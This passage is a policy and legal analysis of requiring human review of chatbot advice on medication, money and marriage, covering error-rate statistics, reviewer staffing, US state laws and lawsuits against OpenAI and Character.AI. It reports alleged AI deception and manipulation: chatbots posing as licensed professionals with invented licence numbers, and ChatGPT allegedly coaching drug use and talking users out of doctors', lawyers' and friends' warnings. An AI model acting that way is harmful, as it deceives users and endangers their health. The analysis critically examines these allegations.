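Suppose physicians check 250 cases and find no serious error. Such errors could still occur, but too rarely to have appeared in those cases. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, the 95% upper bound. If the error rate were higher than this, the check would have found at least one error more than 95% of the time.

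| Cases with no serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors this allows per 100,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 1,200 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 240 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

For a drug renewal, 1.2% is a weak guarantee. The 1,250 cases from Doctronic's first two phases combined would give a stronger one, but in the second phase the patient may have taken the tablets before a physician finds a mistake.

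The calculation assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they notice half, 250 clean cases show only that the rate of serious errors is below about 2.4%. A company can't interpret a clean record without knowing what share of errors its reviewers notice, which is another reason to plant known errors.

It also assumes that future cases will resemble past ones. Results from 250 people renewing blood pressure tablets are weak evidence about sertraline renewals. Updating the model also weakens the evidence, and changing the settings may too. Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That may well be justified, since physicians found many escalations overcautious, but the old record wouldn't cover the newly approved cases.

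The main problem with an agreement rate is that it counts quibbles and dangerous mistakes the same. It is also imprecise. To stay above 98% on 250 requests, Legion can have at most four disagreements, but with four, the true disagreement rate could still be about 3.6%. Nolla combines an agreement rate with a limit of zero serious adverse events, which is better, though 100 patients without such an event would only show that the rate of these events is probably below 3%.

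Sampling in the last phase is good for spotting a general decline but poor for catching rare errors. If the system handles 1,000 renewals a month and two contain a serious error, a 10% sample has about a one in five chance of including at least one of them. Finding the first would take more than five months on average. Reviewers would probably find it sooner if they also checked every case involving a complaint, a side effect or a high-risk drug.

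### The number of reviewers

Utah's pilot is small enough for physicians to read everything, but a large chatbot is too big for that. Assume that a deployer has to arrange 2 million reviews a week, one for every 150 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week, that each review takes five minutes, and that a reviewer spends 30 hours a week reviewing.

The reviews then take 10 million minutes, or about 167,000 hours, and the deployer needs about 5,600 reviewers. At an assumed $60 an hour, their pay comes to $10 million a week. This leaves out supervisors, training, holidays and the extra staff for nights.

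The result depends heavily on the five-minute estimate. A proper conversation with the patient might take fifteen minutes, which would raise the number to about 16,700. Having two people judge every case independently would double that. A company under pressure to cut costs would be tempted to shorten the reviews instead of reducing the number of cases, because the law would still count each case as reviewed.

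At five minutes each, a reviewer handles 360 cases a week. If one in 1,000 contains a serious error, she will see one about every three weeks, after roughly a thousand good answers. These conditions strongly encourage automation bias. For the most dangerous decisions, reviewing a tenth as many cases for 50 minutes each would probably do more good with the same number of people. The other nine tenths would then depend on automatic checks and on how well the deployer chose which cases to review.

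### When the check should end

Review stops being worthwhile when reviewers spoil more answers than they correct. Suppose the AI gives bad answers in a share e of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share c of the bad answers and spoils a share h of the good ones. Review reduces the number of bad outcomes only if e × c is greater than (1 − e) × h.

If the reviewer catches 60% of the AI's errors (c) and spoils 1% of its correct answers (h), the break-even point is an AI error rate of about 1.6%. Below that rate, review does more harm than good. If a missed error does ten times as much damage as a spoiled answer, the break-even point falls to about 0.17%. A drafter should therefore expect to keep review longer for tapering an antidepressant than for choosing an acne cream, even if the AI is equally accurate at both.

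The evidence on real reviewers is mixed. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than the human alone when the human was better than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In a trial by Goh and colleagues (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024), 50 doctors scored about 76% with GPT-4's help and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored about 92%. In the group's later trial (*GPT-4 assistance for physician performance on patient care tasks*, 2025), 92 doctors made decisions about managing patients instead of diagnosing them. Those with GPT-4 did better than those without it, and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

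In these two trials, doctors used the AI as a tool on written cases. They did not sign off on its finished answers, and they could not phone the patient. The results are a good reason to doubt that a reviewer who sees only the transcript will improve on a strong model, but they are much weaker evidence against a reviewer who can find out about the earlier relapse.

A deployer could measure c and h directly. For low-risk requests, such as renewals of an allergy spray, it could randomly send half to a physician and let the other half through without review, then compare side effects, delays and missed doses. That would be more informative than another year of agreement rates. For high-risk requests, it would be safer to keep the reviewer, record what the AI would have done alone, and have outside experts judge both answers without knowing which was which.

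These points suggest some conditions for relaxing a review requirement:

- The regulator sets the highest acceptable rate of serious error in advance, and the 95% upper bound is below it.
- The deployer has measured how many planted errors its reviewers catch, and has corrected the bound accordingly.
- People whom the deployer does not pay have checked the results.
- Relaxation applies only to the kinds of case that were tested, and full review returns after a major change to the model or a serious incident.

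A company might object that a frequently updated chatbot would never leave the first phase. Re-running a large set of old cases on each new version could partly solve this, since full human review would then return only where the new answers differ in important ways. But old cases can't show whether a new version still asks the right follow-up questions, so some live review would have to remain.

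Ending review can also remove benefits that error rates don't measure. Mello points out that physicians use expiring prescriptions to bring patients in for visits, where they may find unrelated problems. The state would have to replace those visits, as it does by requiring regular appointments for people on blood thinners.

### Money and marriage

Good results on renewals would not justify removing the pharmacist when a patient wants to stop a medication. The AI in Utah must send any change of treatment to a human, so the pilot produces no evidence on tapering. Legion's system also refers anyone who shows signs of suicidality or mania to a human, so its agreement rate will come from the easier patients.

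Most of the requirements for a good reviewer apply unchanged to the saver's adviser, but only some of the statistics do. A regulator could check 250 answers for wrong charges, wrong tax rules or a failure to ask about retirement, and the 3/n bound would work as it does for drugs. The bound would not work for investment results. If 250 savers buy similar funds in a year when markets rise, it may be that none loses money, but their results are closer to one observation than to 250. A regulator could therefore use the evidence to decide when to end human review of factual questions, while an agent that moves whole pensions would need a human check for longer.

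There is no error rate to reduce in the wife's case. Two counsellors may agree that she should give the marriage another year, but that would not make it the right decision. A chatbot that matched them 98% of the time would only have learned their values, so a regulator that relaxed review on that basis would be endorsing their opinion about marriage.

Tests can show whether a chatbot could take over some of what a reviewer does for a user. Specialists in domestic violence could mark which of several thousand conversations contain warning signs, such as a husband who times his wife's trips to the shops. A chatbot that missed almost none of these signs, including those mentioned only in passing, would no longer need a person to screen for danger, but users would still need someone to call when it found some.

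## Enforcing the requirement through regulators and courts

Since August 2025, Illinois has required therapists who use AI to write treatment plans to review and approve those plans, and the state can fine anyone who breaks the rule. The law covers only a small part of what people ask chatbots, but people drafting similar laws can learn a good deal from its wording.

### The Illinois therapy law

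The Illinois General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* prohibits any person or company from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. Professionals may not let AI make independent therapeutic decisions, detect emotions or mental states, or communicate therapeutically with clients directly. They may use AI to produce therapeutic recommendations and treatment plans only if they review and approve them.

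Only the rule on recommendations and plans requires human review. The others are bans, so a chatbot that counsels clients would break the law even if a psychologist read every conversation afterwards. Professionals may use AI for scheduling, billing, record keeping and finding referrals. They need the client's written consent to use it on a recorded or transcribed session, and accepting general terms of use does not count as consent.

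The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and public self-help materials that do not purport to offer therapy. The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation investigates violations. After a hearing, it can impose a civil penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The Act does not define what counts as one violation. For a chatbot that held 2,000 forbidden conversations, the maximum penalty would be $20 million if each conversation counted as a violation, but $10,000 if offering the product counted as one violation. A drafter should settle this, because the smaller penalty would hardly deter a large company.

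The Act's list of reviewers would not work for the patient. A schedule for coming off an antidepressant is arguably a treatment plan, but the Act recognises only people with a state licence to provide therapy, such as psychologists, social workers and psychiatric nurses. Pharmacists do not qualify, and the definition expressly excludes physicians, so even the doctor who prescribed the sertraline could not approve the schedule. The legislature probably meant to leave doctors to their own licensing law, but a rule on medication would need a different definition.

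The Act may not cover the wife's conversation. It defines therapeutic communication as communication in a clinical or professional setting, and she is at her kitchen table. The company would also argue that a general chatbot does not offer therapy. The state could reply that the ban on offering therapy applies in any setting, and that a chatbot that comforts her and suggests ways to cope is providing a service to improve her mental health. The outcome might depend on how the company advertises the product. If so, the company could avoid the law by never using the word "therapy".

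The Act also sets no standard for the review itself. A psychologist who approved 200 plans in an afternoon would seem to comply, because the Act has no requirements for time, records or how many errors reviewers catch. A drafter would have to add them.

### What the other bans require

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists the states that had banned them by November 2026: Illinois, Nevada, Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. The rules it counts as bans work quite differently from one another.

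Nevada's 2025 law prohibits companies from offering AI programmed to do what would count as mental health care if a person did it, and from claiming that their AI can provide such care. Adding a human reviewer does not make a therapy chatbot lawful. Therapists may use AI for administrative work, but they must check its output for accuracy.

Tennessee's narrower Senate Bill 1580 forbids companies from advertising or representing an AI system as a qualified mental health professional. A chatbot presented as software could still tell the wife to leave her husband, and the bill would not require a person to review the reply.

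A company that wants to operate in Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island or Vermont should check whether a professional's approval makes an otherwise forbidden output lawful there, because a state's inclusion on Ruder's list does not show that it does. Approval makes otherwise forbidden treatment plans lawful in Illinois, but it is irrelevant in Tennessee, where the offence is the false claim.

### Enforcing professional licences

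States can also use their existing licensing laws. In May 2026 the Pennsylvania Department of State sued Character.AI, alleging that its chatbots had posed as licensed medical professionals and invented a licence number, in breach of the state's Medical Practice Act. *AI in Health Care*, a review by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, notes that commentators have called the suit the first state enforcement action of its kind. White reported that it came out of a task force that had been looking for such chatbots since February.

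A case like this is fairly easy to prove. An investigator asks the chatbot for its licence number, saves the answer and looks the number up. The state does not have to show that the advice was wrong or that anyone followed it. A month after the state sued, the five chatbot sites in White's test were still giving false numbers. One lawsuit had evidently not ended the practice, though the sites' owners had had only a few weeks to react.

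Character.AI could comply by removing the false claim and leaving the advice unchanged, and California's newer law has the same weakness. The *Winters Complaint* (2026), which the litigation group Tech Justice Law filed for a pastor in one of the suits against OpenAI, quotes the law's main provisions. Section 4999.9 of the Business and Professions Code, in force since January 2026, applies the state's existing rules on health care titles to anyone who develops or deploys an AI system. It also forbids wording that implies a licensed human is providing the advice. Covering both developers and deployers is sensible because neither can then blame the other. But a chatbot probably complies if it identifies itself as an AI, even if it then writes a patient a schedule for tapering off a drug.

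The older section 2052 could go much further. It prohibits practising medicine without a certificate, whatever title the person uses. If a court decided that a company practises medicine when its chatbot writes a dosing schedule, the company could lawfully give such advice only through a licensed person. Tailored medical advice would then, in effect, require human review without a new statute.

Plaintiffs are trying the same theory on legal advice. ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license* describes a suit by the insurer Nippon Life, which alleges that ChatGPT encouraged a woman named Dela Torre to challenge a settlement she had agreed to. She then filed 21 motions in the case with its help, according to the complaint. Nippon Life claims harm as her opponent in that case, so a rule aimed only at protecting users would not cover it.

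Licensing can also encourage careful review. ArentFox Schiff warns that health care providers who rubber-stamp AI assessments risk negligence claims. A pharmacist who could lose her licence has a reason to read the plan properly, but also to reject anything unusual. To discourage automatic refusals, a drafter could protect reviewers who follow a written procedure and record their reasons.

### When an answer about money becomes regulated advice

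In Britain, a company generally needs authorisation from the FCA to advise people on investments as a business. Explaining what an index fund is, or what the saver's current fund charges, counts as giving information. Telling him that his colleague's fund is worth buying gives a view on the merits of a particular investment, which is roughly where regulated advice begins. For most authorised firms, advice is regulated only when they make a personal recommendation. An agent that submits the fund switch may also be arranging a deal, which is a separate regulated activity.

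PYMNTS notes that general-purpose chatbots have no such authorisation. The FCA's Mills Review of AI, published in 2026, found that many people who trust chatbots on money do not realise they lack the usual protections. PYMNTS also cites a Lloyds survey in which 56% of UK adults, about 28 million people, had used AI for financial questions in the past year. If chatbots recommended a particular fund to one in a thousand of them, that would be 28,000 pieces of possibly unauthorised advice.

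The FCA has recommended expanded powers over AI in financial services. These powers would matter to the saver only if they covered the makers of general chatbots as well as banks and advisers. Giving regulated advice without authorisation is already a crime in Britain, but the FCA would have to prove that a company selling a general chatbot is in the business of advising on investments.

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers those in the business of advising others about securities, such as shares and funds, for compensation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court held that the Act did not cover the publisher of a newsletter that gave every reader the same advice. The provider of a chatbot that bases its advice on a saver's age and balance would have trouble claiming that exception. It is less clear whether a monthly subscription to a general chatbot counts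 as compensation for investment advice. Much advice about money also falls outside the Act because it concerns debts, budgets or tax.

In October 2026, eight American state attorneys general took another route by filing separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states mainly claim that the company called its products safe when they were harmful, citing examples such as dangerous medical advice and poor tax advice. The suits avoid the question of whether ChatGPT is an adviser by targeting what the company said about its products. OpenAI might therefore satisfy the states by making more modest claims.

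Even full authorisation would not give the saver a human reviewer, because both countries let authorised firms give automated investment advice if they take responsibility for it. Requiring a person to review the saver's fund switch would take a separate rule, like the British duty to take advice before giving up a guaranteed pension.

### Three suits over medical advice

Three lawsuits filed in 2026 could show whether existing law protects people who follow a chatbot's medical advice. All claims below about what ChatGPT did are the plaintiffs' allegations.

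Sam Nelson, a college student, died of an overdose on 31 May 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice* (2026) describes the complaint his parents filed in San Francisco a year later. They allege that ChatGPT first refused to advise him on drugs, but that GPT-4o began coaching him in 2024 and, on the day he died, recommended combining the sedative Xanax with kratom, a plant-based drug. The parents claim defective design, failure to warn, negligence, wrongful death, and breaches of California's unfair competition and AI licence laws. They want damages and an injunction requiring OpenAI to pause its health products. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said that Nelson had used an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

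Scott Winters, a 55-year-old pastor, nearly died of blood clots in his lungs in July 2025. According to his complaint, GPT-4o diagnosed him with a nervous system disorder, wrote him a recovery plan and told him to stay in his recliner. It allegedly said his dizzy spells would become serious only after eight to ten more episodes. GPT-4o told him early on to see a doctor, but he alleges that it did so less often as the conversations grew longer. His doctors thought his immobility had probably caused the clots.

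Winters brings eight claims, including product liability, negligence, unlicensed practice of medicine and invasion of privacy. He also sues OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, personally, alleging that he rushed the model's safety testing. Quartz quotes OpenAI's reply that ChatGPT "is not a doctor" and should never replace medical care. The company also pointed to its terms of service and said newer models are better at recognising when someone needs a professional.

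David Rosenthal, from Washington, alleges that he was hospitalized with mental health problems in 2025, soon after he began consulting ChatGPT. CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* reports his account that the chatbot helped him choose medicines, told him how much to take and reassured him when he ignored his doctor. He argues that this violated California law.

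No jury has decided any of the three. The San Francisco court has joined the Winters case to a group of suits about ChatGPT, according to ArentFox Schiff. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the group began with twelve cases in February 2026, and most of the original allegations concerned delusions and suicide. Tech Justice Law's *ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation Coordinated in California JCCP* explains that one court will handle the pretrial work because the cases share questions of law and fact. Each plaintiff still has to prove his own injury.

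The California AI licence law may not help these plaintiffs much, because it came into force in January 2026 and all three injuries happened in 2025. Courts usually presume that a new statute does not apply to earlier conduct. The claim that OpenAI practised medicine without a licence does not have this problem, because it relies on section 2052, which is older.

Winters wants the court to order OpenAI to make ChatGPT refuse questions about diagnosis and treatment, end conversations automatically when someone needs immediate medical help, and carry stronger warnings. He also wants OpenAI to destroy GPT-4o and pause its health products until independent auditors find them safe. He does not ask for a human reviewer in his complaint. A refusal would leave the patient on sertraline with no plan and nobody to call, and ending the conversation in an emergency could cut off the only contact a person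 has.

A required consultation also might not have saved these men. Church members urged Winters to go to hospital, but ChatGPT allegedly told him that most people, including "well-meaning church members", did not understand his recovery. Rosenthal had a doctor and ignored him. In the Nippon Life case, according to National Law Review, ChatGPT allegedly told Dela Torre that her own lawyer's correct advice was meant to gaslight her. All three cases would arguably have satisfied a rule that required only a conversation with someone else. The rule should also cover what the chatbot does afterwards, for example by forbidding it to talk users out of a professional's warning without sending them back to that professional or to another one.

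A newer suit is even closer to the patient's situation. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that the parents of a woman with epilepsy sued in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT designed a schedule for tapering the anti-seizure medicine that was keeping her alive. Their complaint concerns a specific plan that a pharmacist could have checked in minutes, while Winters's is based on a long series of reassurances.

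### Speech and Section 230

Chatbot companies can argue that their products' answers are speech, which the First Amendment protects. The best-known ruling so far came in a suit against Character.AI over the death of Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was not prepared to hold, at that early stage, that the chatbot's output was speech. The parties settled in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the point.

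The free-speech argument remains serious. In *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), the Supreme Court declined to treat professionals' speech as a separate category with less protection, but it accepted that states may regulate professional conduct that happens to involve speech. The legal risk of a review rule therefore depends heavily on its form. A ban on invented licence numbers is probably the safest, since the Constitution gives little protection to false commercial claims. Requiring a check before an agent moves the saver's pension is also fairly safe, because a transfer is an act. Holding back the patient's answer until a pharmacist approves it is much riskier, because the state would be stopping the patient from reading it.

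The other common defence is Section 230, a 1996 federal law that stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of content that someone else provided. It seems a poor fit for chatbots, because the company's own model writes the answer. The dispute over speech in the Setzer case was about the First Amendment, so ArentFox Schiff probably overstates the ruling by counting it as a rejection of this defence too. Social media cases offer a better comparison. *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss* (Atkins, 2025) reports that a California judge again refused to let Section 230 shield social media companies from claims that their platforms harm young users, and sent three cases to trial. Those platforms mostly carry what other people write, so a chatbot company should find the defence harder to use.

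### Proving that the advice caused the harm

Plaintiffs may have more trouble with causation. Gizmodo reports that a toxicology test found alcohol, Xanax and kratom in Sam Nelson's body, and that ChatGPT had warned him that mixing Xanax with some other drugs could be dangerous. OpenAI could argue that he ignored the warning, or that he would have survived without the alcohol. His parents can answer that ChatGPT gave him specific doses and never told him to get urgent help. *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Can't Be Blamed For Teen's Suicide* (Kang, 2025) reports that, in an earlier case, the company argued that a teenager's own misuse of ChatGPT caused his suicide.

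California courts presume that a company was careless if it broke a safety statute and the violation caused the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to someone it was meant to protect. The company then has to show that it took reasonable care, but the plaintiff must still prove that the violation caused the injury. Winters relies on this rule.

That could defeat many claims under a human review requirement. Suppose again that a consultation would stop only four in ten dangerous tapering plans. If a company unlawfully skips the consultation and the patient is hurt, there is a 40% chance that it would have prevented his injury. Civil courts usually require a probability of more than 50%. Evidence about the patient himself, such as a record of always following his pharmacist's advice, might strengthen his case. Without such evidence, the company could owe him nothing even though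 it broke the law.

A fine avoids this problem because the regulator only has to prove that the company skipped the consultation. Illinois considers harm when it sets the penalty but does not require an injury to impose one. Private suits are still useful because they can compensate people and uncover internal documents, but they are slow. Sam Nelson's parents sued almost a year after his death, over a model that OpenAI had already withdrawn.

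Companies also dispute that they had any duty to act. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes OpenAI's argument, in a case about a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn. A statute can create a duty, but if the duty began only once a company knew that a user was about to make a dangerous decision, the company could reduce its legal risk by not checking. The law should instead require the company to run a detector that meets a tested standard.

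### Federal law, foreign companies and open models

Federal law could override state rules. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot override a state law by itself, which would take an act of Congress or a court ruling that the law conflicts with the Constitution or a valid federal rule. States have licensed doctors since the nineteenth century and therapists for decades, so a review rule written as part of professional licensing may be easier to defend than a general AI law.

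Medical device law could cause a different conflict. ArentFox Schiff reports that a Food and Drug Administration (FDA) advisory committee is considering whether generative AI mental health tools need review before sale. If the FDA approved such a tool through its strictest procedure, users would gain a check before launch, but federal law would block many state claims by injured users that the tool was unsafe.

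The requirement is harder to enforce against foreign companies. The Illinois Act applies to anyone who offers therapy to the public in the state, wherever the company is based, but Illinois may struggle to collect a fine from a small firm abroad with no American office or bank account. The state could put pressure on app stores and payment companies, which have American business to lose, but that would need a separate legal power and would not stop people from visiting a website.

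The requirement is even harder to enforce for open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. The patient could run one on his own computer. He would be both the user and the operator, so no company could notice his question or connect him with a pharmacist. The state could regulate businesses that build products on such a model, but it has no realistic way to supervise private copies, and trying would mean monitoring what people do on their own computers. Most people will probably keep using commercial products because they are convenient, and a rule can work for those products.

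### Decisions that need no licence

Marriage counsellors need a licence to practise therapy, but anyone, including a sister or an advice columnist, may tell the wife to leave her husband. Licensing law therefore gives a regulator almost nothing to enforce in her case unless the chatbot claims to be a counsellor.

General liability law can still apply to relationships when the harm is concrete. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had reinforced her former boyfriend's delusions about her. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) describes her claim that he used it to write false clinical-style reports calling her abusive and dangerous, then sent them to her family, colleagues and clients. A court can judge whether the reports are false and whether he used them to harass her, but it cannot judge in the same way whether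 a chatbot was wrong to encourage a divorce.

A drafter can still write duties for the wife's case that do not depend on whether she should stay in her marriage, such as recognising clear signs of abuse and not alerting a contact she fears. A regulator can therefore check whether those duties were met.

### What an outsider can check

A regulator, journalist or court needs evidence that does not come only from the company. The four main tools reveal different things.

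| Tool | What an outsider can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Test conversations | How the product responds to a scripted user, and whether a reviewer becomes available | What happens to real users |
| Audit logs | When the product flagged a decision, how long the review took and what the reviewer changed | Decisions the detector missed, and what the user did later |
| Incident reports | That someone came to serious harm after following a chatbot's advice | How often it happens, and harms that nobody connects to the chatbot |
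| Account suspension | Whether one account is closed | Whether the user has opened another or changed products |

Test conversations are the best place to start, because an outsider can run them without the company's help. Testers could play the patient and record whether the chatbot gives a tapering schedule before offering a call with a pharmacist. If 300 independent tests produced no failure, the failure rate on that script would probably be below 1%. Testers could also accept the call and describe a much too fast taper, to check the pharmacist as well as the software. For the wife's case, they could play the wife, mention that her husband times her shopping trips, and see whether the chatbot suggests talking things over with him.

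Short tests would miss failures that appear late in a conversation. To show that fewer than 2% of long conversations go wrong, testers would need about 150 long conversations with no failures. At 150 messages each, that is 22,500 messages, so testers would probably need software to play the user. They should use ordinary accounts, since a company that recognised them could treat them better than its customers. The statute should also protect testers from companies that use their terms of service to object to testing.

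A regulator could use audit logs to find problems that tests cannot reveal, such as reviewers who spend 40 seconds on each plan or have approved 3,000 in a row. Logs also help individual users. The Winters complaint can quote ChatGPT's messages at length, which a patient could rarely do after a year of talks with a doctor. The Illinois Act does not require companies to keep logs of reviews, and a new rule should. Because the company writes the logs itself, the regulator would need to compare some entries with what reviewers and users remember. It would also have to inspect a random sample of unflagged conversations, with names removed, to find the decisions that never reached a reviewer.

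Incident reports would reveal some of the rare harms that tests and samples miss. American drug makers must report serious, unexpected side effects to the FDA within 15 days, and a chatbot company could have a similar deadline. Hospitals, pharmacists and families should be able to send reports too, since the company usually does not learn what happened after the user closed the app. A count of reports cannot give an error rate, because nobody knows how many people followed similar advice without trouble. The count may also rise simply because more doctors start asking patients about chatbots.

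Account suspension is the least suitable tool for enforcing review. Companies can close accounts under their own terms, and outsiders usually cannot see why they did so or whether they treat similar users alike. A court can make a suspension binding. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026) reports that the judge in the stalking case required OpenAI to keep the man's account locked until a further hearing in May. That makes sense when the user endangers someone else. But suspending the patient for refusing to call a pharmacist would punish the person the rule is meant to protect, and he could quickly ask another chatbot the same question.
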